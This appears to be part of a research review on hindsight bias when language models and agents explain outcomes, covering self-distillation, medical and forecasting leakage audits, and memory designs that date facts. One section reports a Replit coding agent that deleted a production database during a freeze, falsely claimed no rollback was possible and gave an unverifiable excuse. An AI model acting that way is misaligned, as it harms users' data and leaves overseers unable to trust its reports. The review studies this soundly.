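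The guided responses were also about six times shorter, so this comparison can't separate the effect of expressing less doubt from the effect of writing less. Two other experiments reduced doubt without showing a model the answer. Kim and colleagues penalized the ten words during ordinary reinforcement learning. Responses became shorter and scores fell, though by less than with SDPO. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) describes fine-tuning models on 800 of their own correct solutions, written under an instruction not to express doubt. One model's score on AIME 2024 fell from 13.3% to 6.7% and another's from 16.7% to 3.3%. These differences are only about two and four problems out of 30, but both scores fell. When a model writes "wait, let me check", it often goes on to check, so a model that no longer writes the words may also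 skip the check.

Whether this matters depends on how varied the tasks are. The chemistry questions on which SDPO did well come in six types, and the programming test used the same 131 problems for training and evaluation. The mathematics training set has 14,000 problems, and the evaluation used different ones. When Kim and colleagues trained on 128 mathematics problems or fewer, SDPO quickly reached high scores on them with responses up to eight times shorter. With 512 problems, it fell behind GRPO even in training. The smaller training sets hurt performance on unseen problems the most, and a developer who looked only at the training score would have missed this.

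Updating the teacher along with the student made the losses worse. As the student became more confident, so did the teacher that trained its next version.

### Moving away from the teacher

If copying the teacher suppresses useful thinking, moving away from the teacher might encourage it. *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge* (He, Li et al., 2026) tested this idea on three small Qwen3 models. Suppose the student gives the token "wait" a probability of 10% and the teacher gives it 2%, with all other probability on "so". Ordinary self-distillation pulls "wait" toward 2%. The paper's method instead sets a target proportional to p²/q, where p is the student's probability and q the teacher's, which raises "wait" to 38%.

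A gentler version of this target raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME 2024 from about 26% to 73%, and responses grew much longer. With the stronger version, responses eventually hit the length limit before reaching an answer, and accuracy fell to zero. Putting a solution to an unrelated problem in the teacher's prompt worked almost as well as using the right one, with a peak of 71.5%, so the useful signal can't have been knowledge of the answer. Any finished solution in the prompt seems to make a model write more tersely, and training away from this style seems to make it think for longer.

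They also found that OPSD, an earlier self-distillation method with good results, had been accidentally moving students away from the teacher. OPSD caps how much each token can add to the loss. In the example, the cap stops the loss from raising the probability of "so", and the effective target for "wait" becomes 11.8%, although the teacher assigns it 2%.

The size of the gains is uncertain. He and colleagues switched off the models' long-thinking mode, so the training may have restored an ability the models already had. They also used the highest score from a series of tests on the same 30 problems. But *On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information* (2026) supports the broader point. It compares teachers that saw correct solutions with teachers that saw incorrect solutions to the same problems, and concludes that the method does not require verified solutions.

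These results suggest that, in mathematics, much of the harm from hindsight comes from writing in the manner of someone who already has a solution, rather than from leaking facts. But leaked facts may matter too. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of the method, argues that information is riskier the more it presupposes the solution, because the student may memorize it. A worked solution, for example, presupposes more than an error message does.

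### Confidence that matches accuracy

A model that expresses less doubt isn't necessarily overconfident about its final answers. Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. A common measure, expected calibration error, sorts answers into groups by confidence and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

If a model gives every answer 90% confidence and 60% are right, the error is 0.3.

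Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 18 tasks, both with rationales and with answers alone. Compared with training on answers alone, training with rationales reduced accuracy on 11 tasks, though it added more than 40 points on each of four sets of mathematics problems. It improved calibration on 12 tasks, and on the five where calibration improved most, the average calibration error fell from 0.51 to 0.06. Changes in accuracy and calibration were closely related. On the researchers' fitted line, calibration improves unless accuracy falls by more than about six points.

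GPT-3.5 wrote these rationales without seeing the answers, and the researchers kept only those that reached the correct answer. The study therefore shows that explanations can make a model's confidence more accurate but are a poor addition to some easy tasks. To learn whether rationalization itself does harm, someone would have to repeat the measurement using rationales written with the answer in view.

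### Training on an explanation as an explanation

STaR removes the hint and presents the rationale as reasoning that came before the answer. Light and colleagues' retrospection-only training keeps the attempt and the feedback in the prompt, so the training data doesn't hide that the outcome was known when the explanation was written. The mismatch between P(R | Q, A) and P(R | Q) therefore doesn't occur in the same form, though the explanation can still name the wrong cause.

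GRPO brought the same small model to 48.0% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 49.2% for retrospection, a difference of six tasks that could easily be due to chance. The speed advantage is more convincing. Retrospection reached 49.0% after 1.3 hours of training, while GRPO needed 8.3 hours to reach 48.0%. With a larger model the scores were 58.8% and 55.8%. On SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks, the untrained model scored 23.9% and GRPO reached 25.3%. For retrospection, the paper gives 26.8% in one place and 29.0% in another.

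Training also produced some successes on single tasks that the original model had failed 64 times out of 64. GRPO can't learn from such tasks, because it has no better attempt to reinforce. But the success rates rose to only 1.75% and 3.29%. A model that already succeeded 1.75% of the time would still fail all 64 attempts about a third of the time, so the original model's success rate may not have been zero.

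Several results suggest that the content of the explanations matters:

- When the instructions asked how a successful attempt could have been more direct, later attempts used 12% fewer tokens, although nothing in the training penalized length.
- After training, the model became more likely to repeat 32% of the steps that a grading model had marked correct and 21% of those it had marked incorrect. With GRPO the shares were 44% and 45%.
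- Doubling the weight of sentences about evidence or corrections raised the success rate on training problems from 50.6% to about 54%, a gain that is close to the noise.

If an explanation can steer a model toward shorter work, a false one can presumably steer it too, but Light and colleagues did not plant false explanations to test this.

Their most relevant test for hindsight withheld the final verdict from the explanation writer. Models scored 49.2% whether they were trained on explanations written with or without the verdict. The writer therefore didn't need to know the official result, but could still see the output of tests the agent had run. The instructions also asked the writer to cite evidence for and against a decision and to admit uncertainty when the evidence was insufficient, which may have reduced fabrication.

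### Reflections that become rewards

*RetroAgent* (Zhang, Liu et al., 2026) uses reflections during reinforcement learning in two ways. After each attempt, the agent estimates how much of the task it completed, on a scale from 0 to 1, and writes a lesson. The agent receives an extra reward if the estimate exceeds its best success rate so far on that task, so a failed attempt can still count as progress. The lesson goes into a memory that half of the later training attempts can draw on.

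With Qwen2.5 7B, the better of two versions did much better than GRPO on all four sets of tasks:

| Tasks | GRPO | RetroAgent |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (simulated household) | 77.3% | 95.6% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 66.9% | 82.3% |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 11.2% | 38.3% |
| MineSweeper | 39.3% | 48.2% |

Reflection explains only part of the difference. RetroAgent also gives later rewards less weight than early ones, and that change alone raised GRPO's score on WebShop from 66.9% to 74.7%, about half of the total gain. From there, adding only the progress rewards raised the score to 79.7%, and adding only the lessons raised it to 78.6%. Without its memory, the trained agent's score fell from 82.3% to 77.1%, so most of what it had learned was in its weights.

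GPT-4o, used as a judge, found invented content in 8.8% of lessons from failures and 15.1% of lessons from successes. When the writer could compare the attempt with one that had the opposite outcome, the rates fell to 3.8% and 11.9%. The comparison gives the writer some evidence about which actions mattered, though the outcomes may also have differed by chance.

In the highest-scoring version, the writer is not told whether the attempt succeeded but has to predict it, and training rewards correct predictions. This reward may be flawed because it is multiplied by the attempt's own reward. If a failure scores zero, a correct prediction of failure gets no reward, and a writer could do well by always predicting success. Still, the result is consistent with Light and colleagues' experiment, where the verdict was also missing. Agents can learn a good deal from reviewing an attempt without being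 told how it ended.

### Explaining why the expert's action was better

A writer can also base an explanation on alternatives that an agent has tried. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), an agent starts from an expert's demonstrations. At each step it proposes several other actions, carries them out and records what happens, such as an error message after it enters an invalid date on a flight-booking site. A model then compares these results with the result of the expert's action and explains why the expert's choice was better. The agent trains on the explanation together with the expert's action.

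This addresses the main weakness of a lesson from a single attempt, which relies on a guess about what would have happened otherwise. Here, the claim that another button leads to an error is based on observation. Across eight environments, including websites, tools and a simulated household, the method consistently did better than imitating the expert alone. A related method, which trains the agent to predict the results of its actions without explaining them, also consistently did better. Agents trained with these methods matched or exceeded ordinary imitation with half the demonstrations or fewer, and they improved further with subsequent reinforcement learning.

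Hindsight still poses two risks. The writer knows which action the expert took and must argue for it, even if the expert chose badly or an alternative failed by chance. The writer also sees what each action led to, but the trained agent must produce its explanation before acting. If a price appears only after a click, an explanation that cites the price teaches the agent to state prices it hasn't seen. The consistent gains suggest that such cases were rare or did little harm in these environments, but success rates alone don't reveal how many there were.

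## Audits of records from medicine, forecasting and deployed agents

An auditor can find hindsight in an explanation only by comparing the explanation with a dated record of what people knew at the time. Hospitals and financial markets keep such records, and researchers have used them to audit test cases and forecasts.

### Three ways a diagnosis could reach a test case

Developers test diagnostic agents on the records of real patients. The agent reads a short description of a patient, orders examinations, reads the results and names a disease. Hindsight can enter at two points. The description usually comes from a discharge summary, which a doctor wrote after learning the diagnosis. If the agent orders an examination that the patient never had, another model, called a simulator, makes up a plausible result, often with the final diagnosis in its prompt.

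HindAudit, the method behind the comparison by Zhu and colleagues of arrival records with hospital summaries, separates three routes:

- The simulator's prompt names the diagnosis.
- The simulator's prompt contains the patient's history as the discharge summary tells it.
- The description that the agent reads comes from the discharge summary.

The audit covers 27,489 emergency admissions to one American medical center, with 50 common groups of diagnoses.

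To test the two simulator routes, Zhu and colleagues trained statistical models, called judges, to identify the diagnosis from real laboratory results, then gave them simulated results. If information about the diagnosis leads a simulator to produce results that point to it too clearly, the judges should be more accurate on simulated results than on real ones. They were less accurate on simulated results in every setting. Naming the diagnosis in the simulator's prompt improved the judges' accuracy by at most 1.4 percentage points, so the route that developers guard most carefully had little effect.

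To measure how much diagnostic information the simulated results kept, they used

retention = (p_simulated − 1/50) / (p_real − 1/50)

where p is the average probability that a judge gives to the true diagnosis and 1/50 is the value for pure guessing. General-purpose models that acted as simulators kept 16% to 32% of the information according to a simple judge, and 43% to 62% according to a more flexible one. DiagGym, a model trained on hospital records for this purpose, kept 72% and 76%.

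A smaller analysis of 175 cases suggests that simulators may still inflate some scores. The cases involved diseases that doctors usually identify from laboratory tests, such as kidney failure. An agent listed the right diagnosis among its top five 8.0 percentage points more often when a simulator with the full record supplied the test results than when the agent received the real ones. Real patients often have a normal value where their disease usually produces an abnormal one. The simulator replaced 61% of these values with the typical abnormal ones when it had the full record, and 39% when it had only the patient's sex and main complaint. Zhu and colleagues hypothesize that the simulator raised scores by making patients resemble textbook cases more closely than they really did. They chose this group of cases after the main test.

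### Clues that remain after the name is gone

The third route had by far the largest effect. Four models read several versions of the same 1,053 cases and chose among the 50 groups of diagnoses:

| Text the model read | Correct | Correct after deleting diagnosis terms |
|---|---|---|
| Sex and main complaint | 25.2% | 20.1% |
| Information available on arrival | 25.4% | 21.4% |
| Benchmark-style summary | 39.7% | 36.1% |
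| History from the discharge summary | 45.3% | 41.7% |

Deleting the diagnosis terms lowered every score but did not narrow the gaps. Words such as "melena", which means black stools caused by bleeding, can point to a disease without naming it. Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with an invented patient, a 68-year-old woman whose arrival record lists weakness, a fast pulse and low blood pressure. The later summary includes "black, tarry stools" and daily ibuprofen, which together suggest bleeding in the gut. A filter that searches for the disease's name would accept this summary.

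Replacing the names with a placeholder instead of deleting them made the problem worse. A text classifier's accuracy rose from 49.1% to 52.5%, probably because it could use the number and position of the placeholders as a new clue.

The 14-point gap is only an upper bound on the effect of hindsight, because the arrival records lack what a doctor would have learned at the bedside. The invented patient could have mentioned her stools and painkillers on arrival, or the writer of the summary could have selected those details because they turned out to matter. The data can't show how much of the gap comes from missing bedside information and how much from hindsight.

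The narrative style of the summaries seems to explain little of the gap. When a model rewrote the arrival information in that style, accuracy rose by only 1.5 points. Zhu and colleagues had found the gap after their planned tests of simulators came out negative, so they registered a replication before running it. On 1,091 other patients, the summaries raised accuracy by 11.1 points and the discharge histories by 18.1. The exact size of the effect is less certain, since one model gained 10.0 points from the summaries and only 7.1 from the histories when the prompt was worded differently.

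The gap was smaller for agents that could order examinations and see the real results. Six such agents diagnosed 30.7% of cases correctly from the arrival information, 37.9% from the summaries and 43.2% from the discharge histories. Their ranking hardly changed, so a developer could still use the summaries to find the better agent but would overestimate how well it diagnoses. Training on such summaries might do more harm, because a model could learn to rely on details that nobody will have selected for it in a real emergency. Zhu and colleagues did not test this.

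### Looking for evidence before knowing the results

Picking out the important details is much easier when all the results are visible, even for a model that doesn't know the diagnosis. *From Hindsight to Foresight* (Ling, 2026) measured the difference with DeepSeek V3.2 on 181 cases that a model had diagnosed correctly from the full record.

In one condition, the model saw the initial complaint and asked for one piece of information at a time. A program searched the record for a fact that matched the wording of each request. In the other condition, the model read all the facts, without the diagnosis, and ranked the six most useful. A new session then made a diagnosis from the complaint and the facts obtained so far. It was right in 33.1% of cases after three requests and in 73.5% when it had the three top-ranked facts. Ling continued to twelve requests or facts in 140 of the cases, where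 the rates were 47.9% and 77.1%.

The model fell behind partly because it obtained fewer facts. Only 59% of its first six requests produced a new fact, and the others repeated a known fact or matched nothing. But when Ling cut the ranked list to the number of facts the model had obtained in each case, the list still led to the right diagnosis 63.0% of the time. In a subset of 120 cases, a fixed menu of 103 things to ask about did not improve accuracy after three requests, which was 31.7% with or without the menu.

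One patient was a 22-year-old man with a painful, swollen ring finger. After six requests, the model diagnosed an infected joint, but he had actually torn a tendon. The retrospective ranking put two facts first: his finger had caught in a jersey, and he could no longer bend the fingertip. The model never obtained either. When it requested blood tests, the program returned the man's blood pressure, so the crude matching accounts for some of the gap.

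A reflection on this case might advise the agent to ask first how an injury happened. That may be good advice, but this case alone can't establish it, because the writer already knows that the answer was revealing. Before anyone hears the answer, the value of a question depends on how often it helps with patients who have the same complaint. Ling therefore treats the retrospective ranking as a reference point, not as a standard that a model could have met.

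Asking better questions can probably close part of the gap. On 200 cases from another benchmark, a more structured way of gathering evidence raised diagnostic accuracy by 14.5 points. Ling also screened ten models and found a smaller gap. The models were correct 74.2% of the time when they gathered evidence themselves and 86.5% when they selected it afterward, but in that screen the models that selected the evidence had also seen the diagnosis.

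### Dating the claims in a forecast

Researchers often test forecasting models on past events, because they can score the forecasts immediately. The model has to answer as if it were still an earlier date, but it may have read about the outcome in training, as Cao and colleagues found with stock returns. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, search for such knowledge in the explanation that accompanies a forecast:

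1. A language model splits the explanation into single factual claims and sorts them by type.
2. A claim that states the outcome or its consequences always counts as leaked. A definition or a piece of general background never does.
3. For every other claim, the software searches the web for the date on which the information became public. If that date is later than the forecast date, the claim is leaked.
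4. The model repeats the forecast with many different subsets of the claims. The average change when a claim joins a subset is its Shapley value, a measure of how much it influences the forecast.

The relevant date in step 3 is not always the one in the claim. A basketball player's scoring average for the 2018–19 season, for example, became public only when the regular season ended in April 2019. The final score is

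leakage = Σ |φᵢ| × ℓᵢ / Σ |φᵢ|

where φᵢ is the Shapley value of claim i, and ℓᵢ is 1 if the claim is leaked and 0 if it isn't. Suppose that an explanation has four claims with values of 5, 3, 1 and 1, and only the first is leaked. A quarter of the claims are then leaked, but the score is 50% because the leaked one had the most influence.

Zhang and colleagues applied this method to forecasts by Claude Sonnet 4. The average leakage was 0.3% for 98 Supreme Court cases, 24.0% for 152 basketball salaries and 17.1% for 100 rankings of stocks. The legal explanations relied mostly on old precedents, so they contained few facts from after the forecast date. In one stock example, the model was supposed to rank five technology companies as of December 1, 2019, but its explanation mentioned that Teledyne had announced its acquisition of FLIR Systems in January 2021.

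Knowledge of the outcome can also affect a forecast without appearing in the explanation. The stock forecasts covered the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, which nobody could have foreseen on December 1, 2019. When the prompt told the model to use only earlier information, leakage in the explanations fell from 17.1% to 3.4%, but the correlation between predicted and actual rankings fell only from 0.54 to 0.52. An agent that could use only claims with verified dates reached a correlation of 0.17. The instruction seems to have removed later facts from the explanations without removing much of their influence on the rankings.

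To defend their reliance on explanations, Zhang and colleagues gave the model the task again with its explanation but without the stated forecast, and it produced nearly the same forecast. But this was the same model, so it could have used the same memories again.

### Changing only the date

In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) detect outside knowledge by comparing a model's forecasts instead of reading its explanations. They ask the model to predict the American central bank's interest rate a year ahead, using two prompts with different dates. One prompt is dated May 15, 2005, and gives an interest rate of 3.0%, growth of 3.6% and inflation of 3.5%. The other gives the same figures but is dated February 15, 2030. Both prompts forbid the model to use any knowledge of the world from after May 15, 2002, apart from the figures provided. A model that obeys should have little reason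 to give different answers.

Three open models (Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1) took the test with figures from 80 dates between 2005 and 2025, making 100 forecasts for each prompt. All three failed it for interest rates, inflation and growth. The differences were especially large around the financial crisis of 2007–2009 and the pandemic of 2020.

With the figures for November 2008, all the models gave lower forecasts under the real date than under the fake one. Under the real date, they usually treated the figures as signs of a recession. DeepSeek-V3.1 often gave a plausible reason for this, the unusually low interest rate. Given the same rate under the fake date, however, it treated rising inflation as the greater danger, so the stated reason can't fully explain the forecast. Checking the dates of the claims would not have revealed this, because the interest rate was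 in the prompt.

Failing the test doesn't prove that a model used the outcome, because the forbidden period begins three years before the forecast date. Given the real date, a model might have used events that every forecaster in November 2008 knew about. Eliseev and Seleznev read a sample of the explanations and found few direct references to anything after the forecast date. The models also failed a second test, in which the forbidden period begins on the forecast date, but that test can't distinguish knowledge of the future from ordinary knowledge of the time.

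Individual explanations provide clearer evidence. In a forecast dated August 15, 2008, when oil prices had only begun to fall, Qwen3 referred to their sharp drop in late 2008 and early 2009. Models can also react to dates for reasons unrelated to hindsight. Qwen3's growth forecasts varied with the month even when all the dates were in the future. However, the difference between real and fake dates remained when both prompts used the same month.

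### An agent's account of a deleted database

There is much less evidence from agents in everyday use. One well-documented false account dates from July 2025, when the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building software with a coding agent from Replit. The agent deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, according to Fortune (2025). The database held information on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data and called the deletion unacceptable.

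The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database, according to his posts quoted in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). He tried a rollback anyway, and it worked. The Stack quoted a description of the rollback function that includes the phrase "any database changes", but the same passage refers to the development environment, and the agent had deleted production data. Most of the details come from Lemkin, and the summary in the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* entry repeatedly uses "reportedly".

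The agent's false claim about the rollback may have come from a lack of correct information about the platform rather than from hindsight. Lemkin also complained of fake data and false reports about software tests, but those began before the deletion, so they weren't explanations of it.

Another of the agent's statements is closer to hindsight rationalization. When Lemkin questioned it after the deletion, the agent said it had panicked in response to empty queries. A language model can write such a sentence because people often explain mistakes that way. Neither Fortune nor The Register provides a record of the agent's reasoning before the deletion, so readers can't check whether the empty queries had any effect.

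A false account contaminates a learning loop only if the system stores it or trains on it and a later agent makes a worse decision because of it. Neither outlet reports that any of this happened, but it could. If the agent's memory contained a note that deleted databases are unrecoverable, the agent might tell the next user to give up on data that a rollback would restore. In this case, Lemkin discovered the error by trying the rollback, and Replit responded by changing its software. Masad announced safeguards that work whether or not the agent's explanation was true: a separation between development and production databases, better rollback and a mode in which the agent can only plan.

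An incident review, the analysis a company writes after such a failure, could also enter an agent's memory. Its author also knows the outcome, so the review could contain the same errors as an agent's reflection. No published study appears to have followed such a review, or an agent's own false account, into a deployed agent's memory and measured its effect on later decisions. It is therefore unknown how often these accounts affect agents' decisions outside experiments.

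## Ways to keep what was known before apart from what was learned after

A record of the Replit agent's reasoning from before the deletion would have let readers check its statement that it had panicked. Changing the writing instructions, having several models review the text, or building the reasoning on a skeleton can't replace such a record, because a model still writes the text afterwards. Separating earlier from later knowledge requires either a record made before the result or a judge who doesn't know the result.

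### A record written before the result

For the export agent, a decision record could consist of three entries:

| Entry | Time | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 2:00:03 a.m. | Evidence: A succeeded in 170 of 200 runs and B in 120 of 200; no outage notice. Options: A or B, at equal cost. Predicted chance of success: 85% for A, 60% for B. Choice: A. Reason: better record. |
| Result, linked to the decision | 2:00:09 a.m. | A returned "temporarily unavailable". The export failed. |
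| Lesson, linked to both | 8:00 a.m. | A's record is now 170 of 201. If A returns an error, try B in the same run. |

The agent's software records the times and copies the evidence, and the model supplies the predictions, the choice and the reason. The log accepts new entries but no changes to old ones. A reader can check any later claim that A was likely to fail from the start against the stored prediction of 85%.

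Agent logs can already hold much of what an agent knew when it acted. According to the survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), logging tools record information such as the inputs and results of operations, timestamps, and any reasoning the agent states. *An Agentic Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention System for Personalized Sleep Support* (2026) describes an agent that adjusts a person's smartphone reminders. On each run, the agent records which period of data it examined, which reminders it reviewed, what it decided about each one, and why. One of the researchers tried the prototype on their own data. The trial shows that an agent can keep such a record, but not that the record improves its decisions.

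A log is less useful if the agent writes it after acting, because a crash between the two steps leaves no entry. *Janus* (2026) describes a system that holds back an action until the decision permitting it is safely in the log. The log is hash-chained: a computed code ties each entry to the one before it, so altering an old entry breaks the codes that follow. Someone who controls the entire log could still recompute every code without being detected, unless an outsider holds a copy of a recent one.

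*Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (2026) argues that every lesson needs a link to the trajectory and outcome it came from, because without one nobody can debug incorrect guidance.

Writing a decision record adds some text and a short delay before each action. Its main weakness is that a reason written in advance can also be false. The model might choose tool A because the prompt lists it first, then write that it chose A for its higher success count. The timestamp proves when the model wrote the reason, but not that the reason led to the choice. A developer can test the reason by swapping the two tools' success counts in a copy of the prompt. If the model still picks A, the higher count did not decide the original choice. No published experiment appears to have tested whether keeping decision records leads an agent to write better lessons over time.

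### Two dates for every fact

Suppose A's outage began at 1:40 a.m., the agent ran into it at 2:00, and the company announced it at 9:00. The statement "A was down from 1:40" was true before the agent chose, but the agent could not have known it. A memory that stores only one time per fact might record the outage at 1:40. Anyone who later reconstructs the situation at 2:00 would then include the outage, which is hindsight leakage even though every time in the memory is correct.

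A memory system can separate earlier knowledge from later knowledge by storing both when something was true and when the agent learned it. In *Hindsight Is 20/20*, Latimer, Boschi and colleagues (2025) describe a system called Hindsight that stores each fact with the start and end of the event and a separate "mention time". They credit an earlier system, Zep, with a similar distinction between when a fact is valid and when the system recorded it.

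A developer can reconstruct what the agent knew by keeping only the facts whose mention time is no later than the decision. Hindsight's date search uses the time of the event instead, which suits a question such as "What did we do last spring?" But a search for the half hour before the export would return the outage even if the agent had learned of it the next morning.

Error labels need two dates for the same reason, one for when the error occurred and one for when it could be confirmed. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) examines logs of 209 sessions in which coding agents worked on GitHub, a code-hosting site. The researchers dated each error to the output in which it occurred, even if they could confirm it only later. In one session, they placed an error at 8.4 minutes, when an agent reported that a setup step was missing although it had already inspected the file containing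 that step. They caution that such labels can rest on evidence from after the error, so a live system would need its own way to detect errors as they happen.

Storing a second date adds almost no overhead, but it covers only information that reaches the agent through its prompt and tools. What a model learned in training has no dates attached.

### Telling a model to ignore the outcome

If a model already has the outcome, the easiest remedy is to tell it to answer as if it didn't. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on nine models with 477 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. Some questions had been settled before every model's training data ended, and the rest were settled after every model's training data ended. They told every model to use only knowledge from before January 1, 2023. If the instruction worked, the models should have done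 equally well on both groups.

The models did much better on the older questions. Human forecasters did about equally well on both groups, so the newer questions were not much harder. The instruction closed 48% of the accuracy gap between the two groups overall, with the largest reduction on business questions (91%) and the smallest on politics (33%). DeepSeek V3.2, whose training data reached into late 2024, also predicted events from that period considerably better than GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September 2024. The two models were similarly accurate about events that neither could have read about.

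As with the stock forecasts described earlier, the problem was hard to see in the written reasoning. With the instruction in place, about 98% of the explanations didn't refer to anything after the cutoff. Models trained to reason at length made slightly fewer such references than the others but had a larger gap.

In *ExAnte*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for leaked facts in the models' answers. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all since replaced. For tasks with a single answer, they first checked that the model could recall the later fact, since a model can't leak what it never learned. In one task, the model had to imagine it was an earlier date and predict a company's stock price a year ahead. They counted a prediction within 3% of the real price as leaked.

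When predicting prices, GPT-4o leaked later information 87% of the time if the prompt only set the date, and 7% if the prompt also forbade using such information. But the average distance between its predictions and human analysts' forecasts rose from $72 to $491, so the instruction seems to have replaced remembered prices with poor guesses. In another task, the models had to list notable research papers published before a given date, and no combination of model and prompt brought the leakage rate below 38%. Asking a model to check its own answer and try again was generally most effective, but no prompt removed leakage from every task.

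### Training a model to respect a cutoff

Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*, found that the instruction "Use only information available before May 1, 2009" led to less leakage than "Assume today is May 1, 2009". Both worked better before the question than after it. If the models firmly understood what a cutoff means, wording and placement should make little difference.

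Ding and colleagues trained models to criticize answers instead of producing them. GPT-5.4 received a question, a cutoff date and a proposed answer. It explained any violation of the cutoff, then judged whether the answer was acceptable. The researchers fine-tuned two small Qwen2.5 models on these critiques. Afterward, each model answered new questions without writing a critique first.

The table shows how often models gave the date of an event that, according to the prompt, had not happened yet:

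| Model | Cutoff 1 day before the event | 14 days before | 30 days before |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.6% | 13.1% | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.0% | 11.5% | 5.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 41.8% | 40.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, no extra training | 80.8% | 76.2% | 73.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, ordinary fine-tuning | 35.2% | 41.8% | 30.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, trained on critiques | 1.6% | 0.0% | 0.7% |

A model can easily pass this test by declining to answer, so the last row doesn't show that the problem is solved. The events were unpredictable, so declining was the only correct response, and a model that had learned to refuse such questions would score close to zero. The second task was to write facts about a topic as of a given date, which requires a model to use some of its knowledge and hold back the rest. On that task, training on critiques lowered the same model's leakage from 21.8% to 14.0% and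 raised its accuracy from 61.7% to 66.2%. The trained model still leaked about as much as GPT-5.4, which leaked 13.3% without such training.

Leakage on this task stayed at 22.0% when the critiques covered only whether a statement was true, and not whether anyone could have known it by the cutoff.

Training on critiques requires another round of fine-tuning and a stronger model to write the critiques. Ding and colleagues measured leaked facts but did not measure the hidden influence that Li and colleagues found in explanations that looked clean. All three studies tested answers to separate questions, and none tested agents that learn from their own attempts.

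### Consulting a copy that lacks the fact

Instead of instructing a model to ignore information, one can start a new session of the same model without that information. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) compared the two methods using Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-4.1, with a person's race and gender as the information to ignore.

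The models answered yes or no to 65 decisions, such as whether to approve a loan. Each decision came in versions that differed only in the person's race and gender, plus one that mentioned neither. Christian and Mazor measured how far each answer was from the answer to the version that mentioned neither, using the log-odds of "yes", which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "yes" to the probability of "no". A shift of 3.85 on this scale turns a 50% chance of "yes" into 98%.

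| What the model received | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Race and gender, no special instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| An instruction to ignore them | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| An instruction to answer as if it did not know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| A version without them, later in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

The instructions somewhat reduced the models' favoritism toward particular groups, but they moved individual answers further from the answers the models gave when they actually lacked the information. Even a cleaned version of the case did not help while the original remained in the conversation.

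Christian and Mazor then gave the models the answer from a copy that had seen only the cleaned version, and the models mostly adopted it. Their answers came closer to the uninformed ones than they had under any instruction, and no significant bias for or against a group remained.

Models did not reliably use this option by themselves. When told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 consulted a copy in only 24% of cases and Qwen in 30%. GPT-4.1 never stated the person's race or gender in its requests to the copy, but a third of them revealed the gender through a pronoun. The software should therefore prepare the copy's prompt.

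Nobody appears to have tried this method with outcomes, but it would be simple in the export agent's case. The software cuts the trajectory just before the call to A and gives the first part to a new session, which estimates each tool's chance of success and judges the choice. A second session then receives that judgment and the result, and writes the lesson. Last night's failure isn't in the model's weights, so leaving it out of the prompt removes it completely. The method can't remove outcomes the model was trained on, such as that of a famous event or of an attempt later added to its fine-tuning data. The software also has to check the mention time of every retrieved memory, because a note from the next morning could reveal the result.

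This method requires at least one more model call for each decision under review, which adds some delay. The lesson writer can also overrule the copy. In a second experiment, the models decided disputes between the user and someone else after receiving the verdict of a copy that did not know which side was the user's. GPT-4.1 accepted 83% of the verdicts that favored the user and 76% of the others. A lesson writer who knows that the export failed might similarly accept "the choice was poor" more readily than "the choice was sound". Comparing the lesson with the copy's verdict would at least show the disagreement.

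### Memories that keep their sources

The methods described so far are meant to prevent bad lessons. A memory can also store enough evidence for the agent to notice a bad lesson later. In WikiTrace, built by Lee and colleagues, each lesson links to the complete trajectory and to a summary of why the attempt succeeded or failed. The agent starts a task with all the lessons in its prompt and is instructed to open the linked files when a lesson lacks a needed detail, conflicts with another lesson or comes from a failed attempt.

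In one case from a crafting game, a lesson from a failed attempt wrongly ruled out a procedure that another lesson recommended. An agent with only the lessons followed the mistaken lesson and failed. With WikiTrace, the agent opened the record of a successful attempt, saw that the procedure worked, and completed the task.

The agent's average score was 90.2 with WikiTrace and 87.0 with the lessons alone. Lee and colleagues also measured how often the agent failed tasks that it usually solves without memory. It failed 6.5% of attempts at these tasks with the lessons alone, 4.5% with WikiTrace, and 9.7% when it ran again without memory, so even the lessons alone prevented more of these failures than they caused.

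The links may not explain all of the improvement, because the agent with lessons alone also lacked the instruction to question those lessons. In the three text-based environments, attempts in which the WikiTrace agent opened no files still scored 0.6 to 12.4 points higher than the same attempts with lessons alone, and the agent reported using fewer lessons. The instruction may have made it more selective. But the advantage was larger when the agent opened a file, especially on hard tasks.

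WikiTrace costs 1.17 times as much per task as using the lessons alone, and its prompt grows with every lesson. A link also can't supply evidence missing from the trajectory. For example, the export agent's trajectory would not show whether A's outage was permanent.

Lee and colleagues did not test for outcome bias. The model that wrote the lessons always knew whether the attempt had succeeded, and they never gave it the same trajectory with the opposite label. They also built the memory before the test and froze it, so the result doesn't show what happens when an agent keeps adding its own lessons.

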